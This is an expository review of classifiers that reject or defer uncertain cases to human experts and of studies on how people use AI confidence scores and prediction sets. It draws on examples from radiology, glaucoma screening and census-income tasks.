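It is often hard to weigh errors against reviews, because a missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit. A hospital may find it easier to fix the number of reviews, or to set a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier decides. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with only the threshold differing. Given the true probabilities, the best policy is to accept answers whose conditional risk (their expected loss) is below the threshold and reject those above it. The system may have to choose at random for cases exactly at the threshold to meet the target precisely.

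With a fixed budget, the threshold depends on how many cases can be reviewed. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a two-class classifier with calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer. If the classifier gives the positive class a probability $p$, a review removes $\min(p, 1-p)$ errors on average, so reviewing the cases with $p$ closest to 0.5 maximises accuracy. Removing one error takes about two reviews near 0.5, but 25 where the error probability is 4%. Chow's rule stops there because 25 reviews at 20 each cost 500, as much as the error they prevent.

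A limit on reviews therefore implies a price for each one. If a hospital's 200 daily reviews cover only the scans with an error probability above 8%, the hospital is acting as if each review cost 40. If another radiologist could review scans accurately for 20 each, the extra reviews would save more than they cost.

Which cases are best to review also depends on how success is measured. Muric and Minton point out that for the F1 score, which ignores correct negatives, the best cut-off between the classes is half the highest F1 score the classifier can reach. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, so the most valuable reviews need not be centred on 0.5. In their simulations, they count true positives and find that the upper threshold makes little difference, which they attribute to the distribution of the scores. But by their formula it cannot make any difference, because a true positive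 is counted whether it is labelled automatically or by a perfect reviewer. This count therefore gives no reason to review likely positives, even though reviewing them would catch false alarms.

To limit the error rate among the classifier's own answers, a developer can look for a threshold that achieves the target on held-out scans. But the result may be luck. If the true error rate is 1%, a classifier will still get 300 scans in a row right about 5% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this by using an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate:

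1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which so few errors would occur with probability $\delta/k$. Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and $k$ is the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the search range each time.

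For 5,000 cases, the search takes 13 steps. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also covers only the average error rate among accepted cases, so the rate may be higher for some groups of patients.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate, and set $\delta$ to 0.1%:

| Target error rate | Coverage on test images | Error rate among accepted test images |
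|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The test error rate was below the target for all six targets tested, but the published upper limits appear too low for 99.9% confidence. For the 1% target, the threshold accepted 3,911 of 5,000 held-out images, with 31 errors. The formula in step 3 gives an upper limit of about 1.5% from these counts, compared with the published 0.99%. If the true error rate were 0.99%, a sample this size would contain 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time. A developer who needed the full guarantee would have to accept fewer images.

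Thresholds set by a budget or by a test on held-out cases need only a good ranking of the cases, whereas Chow's threshold of 0.04 works only if about 4% of predictions with a stated 4% chance of error are wrong. For classifiers with inaccurate probabilities, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images from several sensors. For example, a scan classifier that is overconfident only when it answers "normal" could have a stricter threshold for that answer.

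### When the person finds the case harder still

The classifier's uncertainty measures how likely the classifier is to be wrong, but a scan that is hard for the classifier may be even harder for the radiologist. Here are three scans, with the same costs of 500 for an error and 20 for a review:

| | Classifier's error probability | Radiologist's error probability | Expected cost if the classifier answers | Expected cost if the radiologist answers |
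|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 10% | 3% | 50 | 35 |
| Scan B | 30% | 40% | 150 | 220 |
| Scan C | 6% | 1% | 30 | 25 |

Deferring a scan to the radiologist is worthwhile when the classifier's error probability exceeds the radiologist's by more than four percentage points. The hospital should therefore defer scans A and C. For scan B, it should accept the classifier's answer or order another test. If the radiologist has time for only one review, it should be scan A, where the difference is largest. A system that ranks scans by the classifier's uncertainty would defer B first, although the radiologist is more likely than the classifier to get it wrong.

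The radiologist may also have information that the classifier lacks, so a scan can be worth deferring even when the classifier is fairly confident. The classifier's output doesn't show which scans these are, so the system also needs a record of how well the radiologist does on different kinds of case.

### Training a system to defer

Learned deferral uses such a record. For each training case, the developer needs the input, the correct class and the person's answer. One approach is to train one model to classify and another to predict whether the person will be right, then defer when the person is more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this can fail when the classifier is too simple for the task. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is always right about the larger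 group, and the classifier can separate classes only with a straight line. A classifier trained without regard to the expert will probably learn a line that fits neither group well. Training that takes the expert into account lets the classifier ignore the larger group and fit its line to the smaller one.

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds an extra class, "defer", to the classifier's outputs. Ideally, training would minimise the number of errors that the classifier and the person make between them. But a small change to the network's weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so it gives no indication of which changes would help. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the number of errors. If $q_y$ is the softmax share of the correct class and $q_{\perp}$ is the share of "defer", Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is

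$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln q_y - \ln q_{\perp} & \text{if the person was right} \\ -\ln q_y & \text{if the person was wrong} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the correct class has a share of 50% and "defer" has 30%. If the person was right, the loss is 1.90, and training can reduce it by raising the share of "defer". If the person was wrong, the loss is 0.69, and training can reduce it only by raising the share of the correct class, which means lowering the share of "defer" or the wrong classes.

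Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the actual error rate, given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. Suppose the true class probabilities for a scan are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the person has an 80% chance of being right. The surrogate is lowest when the four shares are in the proportions 60, 30, 10 and 80, which makes them 33%, 17%, 6% and 44%. "Defer" correctly has the largest share, because the person's 80% chance of being right is higher than the 60% probability of the most likely class.

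A real network has limited data and a fixed form, so consistency does not guarantee good decisions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also consider realizable H-consistency, a guarantee for a restricted set of models. If some model in the set, working with the experts, would make no errors, then minimising the surrogate over the set will find such a model. Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that the 2020 surrogate lacks this property. Mao and colleagues constructed a family of losses that has it for several experts, and proved that one member is also consistent in the original sense.

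One-stage methods train the classifier together with the part that decides who should answer, while two-stage methods train only that part and leave a finished classifier unchanged. One-stage training lets the classifier specialise in what the person finds difficult, as in the two-group example. But the classifier may then be poor at the cases it normally passes on, which matters if the radiologist is off sick. Two-stage training is more practical for a hospital that has bought a classifier and cannot retrain it.

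### Several experts, few labels and tired people

With several experts, it is best to give each case to the expert or classifier most likely to be right. The natural extension of the 2020 method has one "defer" class per expert. Suppose ten experts each have an 80% chance of being right about the scan in the last example. The ideal share for "normal" is now 6.7%, and each expert's is 8.9%. Each expert still correctly scores higher than "normal", but the gap has shrunk from 11 percentage points to 2, so a small estimation error can reverse the order.

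*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design also distorts training. Each expert who is right adds a term to the loss that pushes down every other share, including that of the correct class. An earlier remedy rewarded only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right, but this pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist who starts slightly behind may never receive any cases. Montreuil and colleagues instead use an ordinary softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, their method did better than the shared softmax in all 36 matched comparisons.

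The best expert may also depend on what information each one receives. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both the expert and any extra information to buy for that expert. For example, if a radiologist gets 10% of certain scans wrong without the patient's earlier images and 4% with them, and each error costs 500, those images are worth up to 30 per scan. They prove that multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information can favour the wrong expert. Expensive information that nobody would buy for an expert can still count against that expert.

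Training data is hard to collect because standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that requests at most one answer per case. The algorithm keeps a pool of candidate rules for assigning cases to experts. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer if the candidate rules differ about the expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, so that the selection doesn't bias the result. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert answers.

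The available experts can change too. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that keeps learning as cases arrive. In an experiment with three simulated experts, it beat a rule that picks an expert at random whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.5. But that rule was easy to beat, because each expert was knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes.

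A person's accuracy can change during a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues trained a system that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and uses the person's recent results. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts based on three real annotators whose accuracy had varied. For the expert based on an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the combined accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest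 gain could have been due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on the person's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the person's accuracy differed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for deferred cases. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues also reported gains on chest X-rays, but they deliberately exaggerated the simulated changes in accuracy in that test, so the gains may not be as large in a hospital.

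### Deferral without extra training

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to assign cases to experts without training a deferral system. It uses conformal prediction to produce a prediction set for each case. If the set contains one class, the system accepts it. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling those classes apart. For example, if the set is "normal" and "benign", the method takes each expert's past cases where both the correct class and the expert's answer were one of these two, and calculates how often the expert was right. An expert who is poor at recognising malignant growths can therefore still be the best choice for such a case. Adding a new expert requires only a sample of that person's answers.

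They compared this with learned deferral on CIFAR-10, using human annotators' answers, and on HAM10000, a set of skin images, using simulated experts. The ranges cover three types of network, and the learned method is the pretrained version of one that Verma and colleagues published in 2023:

| | Accuracy | Share deferred | Expert labels used, per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, conformal | 99.2–99.5% | 49–64% | 1,500 |
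| CIFAR-10, learned | 99.6% | 100% | 50,000 |
| Skin images, conformal | 89.6–90.8% | 32–39% | 840 |
| Skin images, learned | 89.2–90.2% | 7–15% | 8,000 |

Bary and colleagues estimate that on CIFAR-10, the learned method needs at least 11,400 labels per expert to beat their conformal method reliably, or 17,200 without pretraining. Theirs uses 1,500, which is 87% to 91% fewer. The saving in experts' time is less clear. The learned method deferred every CIFAR-10 image, probably because the best annotator was 99% accurate and deferral carried no penalty. On the skin images, the conformal method deferred at least twice as many cases as the learned one. The conformal method also assumes that an expert is equally good at all images of a class. It decides whether to defer based only on the size of the prediction set, so it can send radiologists a scan that is even harder for them than for the model.

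Rare classes cause a further problem for deferral based on prediction sets. Because the coverage guarantee is an average, a system can meet it while nearly always leaving out a rare class. Singh and colleagues tested this on 15 unbalanced datasets, including one of card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. On the most unbalanced data, the sets contained the correct class for less than 1% of the rare cases. If the set for a fraud contains only "legitimate", the system accepts the wrong answer and no one reviews it. Calculating a separate cut-off for each class raised the coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

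### Learned deferral against plain uncertainty

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (August 2025), Wundram and Baumgartner compared learned deferral with thresholds on uncertainty. They used 101,442 fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye). About 3% showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres and can cause blindness. They kept 10% of the images for testing and built every method on a ResNet-50.

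One of the two learned methods was one-stage, and the other was two-stage and passed an ensemble's outputs to a small second network, which either classified the image or deferred it. The five uncertainty methods were the softmax percentage, a deep ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network. All but the softmax percentage measured uncertainty by how much ten predictions for the same image varied.

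Wundram and Baumgartner judged deferral by the balanced accuracy on the remaining images, which is the average of the accuracy on glaucoma images and the accuracy on healthy ones. Balanced accuracy should rise as a method defers more images, if it defers the right ones. It did with softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network. With the two learned methods, it rose at first but fell after the share deferred reached about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Changing the deferral rate of the learned methods also meant retraining them with a different penalty for deferring, and a slight change in that penalty could change the rate greatly. The uncertainty methods needed only a new threshold, although small changes to it sometimes made the system defer every image.

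The two-stage method mostly deferred images with glaucoma. Deferring the ones it would miss could have prevented many errors, because without deferral it missed about 170 of the roughly 300 glaucoma images in the test set, and these made up nearly half of its errors. But the falling balanced accuracy suggests that it kept many of these and deferred many it would have recognised. Deferring the recognised ones gains little, because a screening programme would send them to a doctor anyway.

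Monte Carlo dropout also did badly, with balanced accuracy falling steadily as it deferred more images. Some of this fall may be due to how balanced accuracy is calculated. Suppose a classifier recognises 20 of 30 glaucoma images and raises 100 false alarms on 970 healthy ones. It defers 12 of the recognised glaucoma images, 60 of the false alarms and 28 healthy images it had classified correctly. The error rate among its remaining answers falls from 11% to 5.6%, and it misses no more glaucoma than before. But its balanced accuracy falls from 78% to 70%, because the ten missed cases are now a larger share of the remaining glaucoma images. Wundram and Baumgartner's results therefore don't show whether dropout increased or reduced the overall error rate.

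They repeated the test with blurred and noisy images. Blur made little difference to most methods, but with noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as expected. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that its threshold would have to be set to the fourth or fifth decimal place, which is hardly practical. The two-stage method was consistently more likely to defer images it had classified correctly than images it had misclassified. With the one-stage method, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes led to fewer deferrals.

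SWAG did best overall, and the study is good evidence that learned deferral can do worse than a simple threshold on uncertainty. But it covers one dataset and only two learned methods, neither of which learned from a person's answers. Both used a fixed penalty for deferring, so they could learn to predict the classifier's errors but not a doctor's. The study does not show whether learned deferral does better when it can use a doctor's record.

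Wundram and Baumgartner also tried images from Chákṣu, a dataset photographed with a device that did not appear in the training data. Here are the results without any deferral, where a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing:

| Method | Balanced accuracy, original data | Glaucoma recognised, original data | Balanced accuracy, new device | Glaucoma recognised, new device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
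| Softmax | 74% | 53% | 44% | 4% |
| Deep ensemble | 74% | 49% | 51% | 4% |
| SWAG | 77% | 71% | 46% | 71% |
| Bayesian network | 67% | 39% | 54% | 17% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77% | 65% | 55% | 29% |
| Learned, one-stage | 75% | 64% | 55% | 58% |
| Learned, two-stage | 71% | 44% | 50% | 0% |

SWAG detected as much glaucoma as before, but only by also classifying most healthy eyes as diseased. None of the models was usable on the new images, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on those images.

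## Do people judge a classifier's advice better when they see its uncertainty?

Deferral gives each case to either the classifier or a person. In many workplaces, a person instead decides every case and treats the classifier's answer as advice, with a confidence score beside it. The score can improve decisions only if it is lower when the advice is wrong, the person understands it, and it adds to what the person already knows.

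As with deferral, a case that is hard for the classifier may be even harder for the person. Someone who sets aside low-confidence advice, as the score's designers intended, can then make more mistakes than someone who accepts every answer.

### Following the number without deciding better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people, recruited online, to guess whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, made a guess, and then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

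People who saw the model's confidence score chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the score chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. But the accuracy of the final answers did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. Alone, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was ahead at every confidence level. This matters because in a two-class task, exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree, so

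$$\text{model's accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy} = P(\text{only the model is right}) - P(\text{only the person is right})$$

If the model is more accurate than people at a given confidence level, it is right in most of their disagreements at that level. The average participant would have done best by always accepting the model's answer, whatever its confidence score. To do better, participants would have needed a way to tell when they were right and the model was wrong.

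The experiment also tested whether people would benefit from having information the model lacked. Some participants used a model that was not given the individual's marital status, and the researchers told them so. The extra information made no significant difference, but it gave people little advantage, since leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83% on ordinary test data. With just 36 people who saw the score and 36 who didn't, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

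### How large the gains are

A larger experiment did find a gain. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to choose between two answers to questions about incomes, credit risks or students' grades. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its uncertainty. Judging from the test statistics, the prediction alone raised accuracy a lot, by about 1.15 standard deviations of the participants' scores. Adding the uncertainty raised it by a further 0.27, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty did better than the model, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction.

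A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four ways of displaying the uncertainty: a single value or a range, each drawn as a needle on a gauge or as a pattern of dots. The researchers expected the ranges and the dots to work better, but accuracy was about the same with all four.

Marusich and colleagues attribute some of the earlier disappointing results to badly calibrated scores and describe their own as well calibrated, but their evidence for good calibration is weak. They calculated the Brier score for each case and found that it was below about 0.25 where the model was right and above that where it was wrong. This would happen with any two-class model, even an overconfident one, because a score below 0.25 means that the model gave the correct class more than half of the probability. The experiment shows that one model's uncertainty helped people a little, but not that good calibration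 was the reason.

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, studied more closely when advice helps. They gave 112 people an updated version of the income task, with cases chosen so that the person and the model were each sure about half of them. The first group saw only the model's prediction, and the second also saw its confidence. The third saw both, plus how often the model correctly identified each class, and the fourth saw all of this plus explanations.

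People gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident, even in the group that saw only the prediction and couldn't tell how confident the model was. This is probably because people change their minds more readily when they are unsure, and the model is usually right when its confidence is high. So the pattern doesn't show that displaying the confidence helped. Final accuracy was significantly above the model's 75% in every group except the prediction-only one. That looks like better evidence for the display, but the two groups with the most information had started out more accurate, and they did not improve significantly on their own first answers.

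The display did affect how much people felt they relied on the model. People who saw the prediction and its confidence rated their reliance 19% higher when the model was confident. In the other three groups, ratings hardly varied. More information seems to have made people pay less attention to the confidence score.

The income task is also limited because Zhang and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues, and Papantonis and Belle all used the same census data and recruited members of the public with no special knowledge of it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested two quite different tasks, with 20 people in each group and a system that was right on six questions out of ten. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw the system's answer and its probability for every option had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%, but they did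 not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer. On logic questions from a law school admission test, accuracy was 47.0% with the probabilities and 48.5% without them.

For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated that a simple rule would have been right 69.5% of the time. The rule accepted the system's answer when the top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It caught slightly fewer of the system's errors than the participants did (31% against 38%), but accepted more of the system's correct answers (95% against 76%). The probabilities apparently contained useful information that people didn't use. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, though, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

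### Numbers that people misread or distrust

One possible reason people don't use the information is that they don't know what to make of a percentage. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 photographs of skin marks showed cancer. The participants were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing the advice of a classifier that was right on 12 of the 15. Participants who saw the classifier's confidence as a percentage were no more likely to switch to its answer when the score was higher, whether or not the researchers had corrected its calibration. Higher confidence did make participants more likely to switch in a group that read a sentence about frequencies instead.

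However, that sentence was unusual because it applied the classifier's confidence twice. For a confidence of 72%, it stated that the classifier would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. For a confidence of 95%, the same method gives 95 and 90, so a difference of 23 percentage points in confidence becomes a difference of 39 between the final numbers. People may have responded to this exaggeration as much as to the wording. Zhang and colleagues also got a response with frequencies, using a much simpler sentence, which is some support for the format itself.

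Understanding the score better did not protect people from bad advice. When the classifier was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 57% of cases with the frequency wording and 44% with no score. That difference could easily be due to chance. All of these cases came from three photographs, and the classifier's original confidence in its wrong answers to them was 94%, 82% and 64%, so people who trusted high scores would have been misled at least once.

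In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read ten statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Each came with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector, shown on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The participants gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The more confident the detector was, the further their verdicts were from its own, especially when it called a statement a lie. The researchers had expected the opposite, at least when people knew the detector was accurate. On average, participants rated the statements that the detector called lies 19 points closer to true than it did.

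Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to call someone a liar and overrate their own ability to spot lies. Both explanations are plausible, but part of the effect may come from how the study measured it. If the detector gives −45 and a participant gives −20, both scores mean "lie", but the study counts a deviation of 25 points. Someone who ignored the detector and rated every statement +25 would also seem to reject its lie judgments more strongly as its confidence in them rose.

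People overruled the detector, and this made their judgments worse. With a detector that was right 89% of the time, the chance that a participant rated a random true statement above a random lie was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. But the researchers had assigned the detector's confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than an indecisive one, and the confidence could not help participants decide when to accept a verdict. No group saw the verdicts without the confidence, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether showing it made people's judgments better or worse.

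### Learning to correct a misleading score

Most of these experiments gave people little time to learn how reliable a score was, and that experience probably matters a great deal. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, who found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

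Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct a misleading score. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the system was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the system was right half the time, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence meant.

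The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the score. In the standard version, right answers usually had confidence above 50% and wrong ones below it. In the overconfident version, the dividing line was about 75%, and in the underconfident version it was about 25%. The reversed version gave right answers low confidence and wrong answers high confidence.

| Version of the score | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
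|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfident and underconfident scores, and by the end they did as well as those who saw the standard score. People who saw the overconfident version at first accepted 62% of the system's wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

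Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model of how a person converts the stated confidence $c$ into a belief $v$ that the system is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

$b$ is the person's baseline trust, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in the score. After each round, both shift in proportion to the gap between what the person believed and what happened. At the start, people behaved as if 50% confidence meant the system was right about 65% of the time. After 50 rounds with the overconfident version, they had become more sceptical overall but also more sensitive to the score, with $b$ falling from 0.62 to −1.9 and $w$ rising to about 2.8. With those values, a person treats a stated confidence of 50% as a 13% chance that the system is right, and a stated 80% as an 88% chance.

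The reversed version was much harder. Li and Steyvers counted people as having failed to learn if they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds. By this measure, 44% of people with the reversed score failed, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, the people who failed ended with a $w$ of almost exactly zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign, but they ignored the score instead of learning to read it in reverse. Reversed scores can also arise unintentionally. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to eye images, one of their deferral systems became more likely to defer its correct answers than its mistakes.

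The experiment was easier than real work, mainly because participants got immediate feedback. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and patients whose scans look healthy often don't have a biopsy. The system's high error rate also gave participants many mistakes to learn from. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would make only about five errors in 50 cases.

The confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than most real scores do. An ideal observer could have judged the system correctly 97% of the time. The published settings imply that, in the overconfident version, answers with a stated confidence of 70% were right about a quarter of the time and those with 80% about 95% of the time, so participants only had to find one cut-off between the two. The standard version was not calibrated either, since answers with a stated confidence of 60%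 were right about 96% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people can quickly find the useful cut-off on an unfamiliar scale, but not that they can learn to tell a 70% chance of being right from an 80% chance.

### A list of candidates instead of a number

Prediction sets show uncertainty by their length instead of a percentage. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested these sets on 450 people with three tasks: identifying objects in photographs that flashed up for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three classes every time, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers adjusted the conformal sets to contain the right answer about as often as the top three did. The table gives the differences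 in accuracy in standard deviations:

| Task | Top three against no help | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The conformal sets were better on all three tasks. They were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 classes, and they helped most when they contained only one class. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the classifier giving people a single answer when it was confident. People without help also did worse on cases with larger sets, so again the cases that were hard for the classifier tended to be hard for people.

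No group in this experiment saw only the classifier's top answer, with or without a confidence score, which is what most systems already show. People with conformal sets might not have done better than such a group. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time, while the classifier's top answer was right 67% of the time. The classifier alone also did better on names, but not on objects. For objects that the classifier often got wrong, such as bandages and buckets, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

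Other researchers have made different comparisons, so their results are hard to combine. In 2022 Varun Babbar and colleagues compared showing people sets with showing them a single top prediction. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, cite this study as evidence that sets can raise people's accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters hand-picked images, including ones where the top prediction was wrong, which would favour the sets. In 2023 Eleni Straitouri and colleagues proposed a system that makes experts choose from the set. According to Cresswell and colleagues, that paper tested only simulated experts, and a follow-up with real people compared being forced to choose from the set with being free to ignore it. The follow-up therefore did not test whether a set is better than no help.

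Forcing people to choose from the set prevents them from picking a wrong class outside it, but makes them wrong whenever the set omits the right class. If the sets contain the right class 95% of the time, people can be right at most 95% of the time. The rule is therefore most useful for people who often pick classes that the classifier has correctly ruled out. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people could ignore the sets but chose from them 92% to 99% of the time, so forcing them could have changed only a few answers.

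*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set doesn't determine how a person should use it. Suppose a system lists every class with a share of at least 20%. A scan with shares of 70% for "normal" and 25% for "benign" gets the same two-class set as one with shares of 48% and 47%. Someone who sees only the set can't tell that "normal" is a much better guess than "benign" for the first scan. People have to choose between the listed classes using their own knowledge, so a set's value depends on how well they can tell those classes apart. This probably explains some of the variation between tasks.

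Noorani and colleagues reverse the order so that the person's knowledge comes first. The person lists the plausible classes, and the system removes some and adds others, using one threshold for classes on the list and another for the rest. The developer limits how often the system may remove the correct class from the list and sets a minimum for how often it must add the correct class when the person missed it. In their tests, the combined sets could be smaller than the person's or the system's own sets, contain the right answer more often, or both. The tests measured the quality of the sets but not the decisions people would make with them.

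### Matching the score to the person's own confidence

The experiments keep returning to the relation between what the classifier knows and what the person knows. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, summarise an argument from 2023 by two of them that even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead a sensible person because calibration ignores this relation. Here is an example with 400 patients, 100 in each cell:

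| | Classifier gives a 40% chance of disease | Classifier gives a 60% chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects disease | 70 are ill | 55 are ill |
| Doctor does not suspect disease | 10 are ill | 65 are ill |

The classifier is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients in the left column (40%) and 120 of the 200 in the right column (60%) are ill. Suppose treatment is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 60%. Among the patients the doctor suspects of being ill, the right policy is to treat those with the lower score and not those with the higher one. A doctor who uses the score in the natural way, becoming more willing to treat as it rises, can never follow that policy.

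The proposed remedy is human-aligned confidence. A score is perfectly aligned if the chance of disease never falls when the doctor's confidence and the classifier's confidence both stay the same or rise. Developers can bring a score closer to alignment by calibrating it separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the system would display 70%, 55%, 10% or 65%, depending on the cell. The system would have to ask for the doctor's opinion first, and its scores would be only as good as the doctor's reports of their own confidence.

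A classifier can be aligned and still disagree with the doctor. Alignment makes the information in a score easier to use, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is useful. For example, a score that copied the doctor's confidence would be perfectly aligned as long as that confidence rose with the chance of disease, but it would tell the doctor nothing new.

The main evidence from people is a 2025 study in which 703 participants predicted the outcome of a card game with AI advice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez gave three groups the same AI model but different mixes of cards, which changed how well the model's confidence aligned with the players' own. A fourth group used a version of the model adjusted to improve this alignment. Groups with closer alignment made better decisions.

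In the 2026 paper, Corvelo Benz and colleagues study whether alignment also makes it easier to learn how to use a score. With four levels of personal confidence and ten levels of AI confidence, a person might have to learn the best decision for each of 40 combinations. If the score is aligned, they only need to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. The researchers measure regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let $H$ be the number of personal levels, $B$ the number of AI levels and $T$ the number of decisions. Without assuming alignment, they show that for any learning method there is some problem where expected regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{HBT}$. They also give a method whose regret, under perfect alignment, grows no faster than $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, so more AI levels no longer slow learning.

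They tested this on data from the card game and from an older study in which 471 people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and incomes. Alignment was imperfect in both datasets. Even so, methods that assumed the right decision would follow the order of the AI's scores had less regret than a method that learned each combination separately, except on the income task, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's score. But the learners were algorithms run on recorded answers. Also, the AI's confidence in the older study was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence, so it was probably closer to the participants' own than an ordinary classifier's would be.

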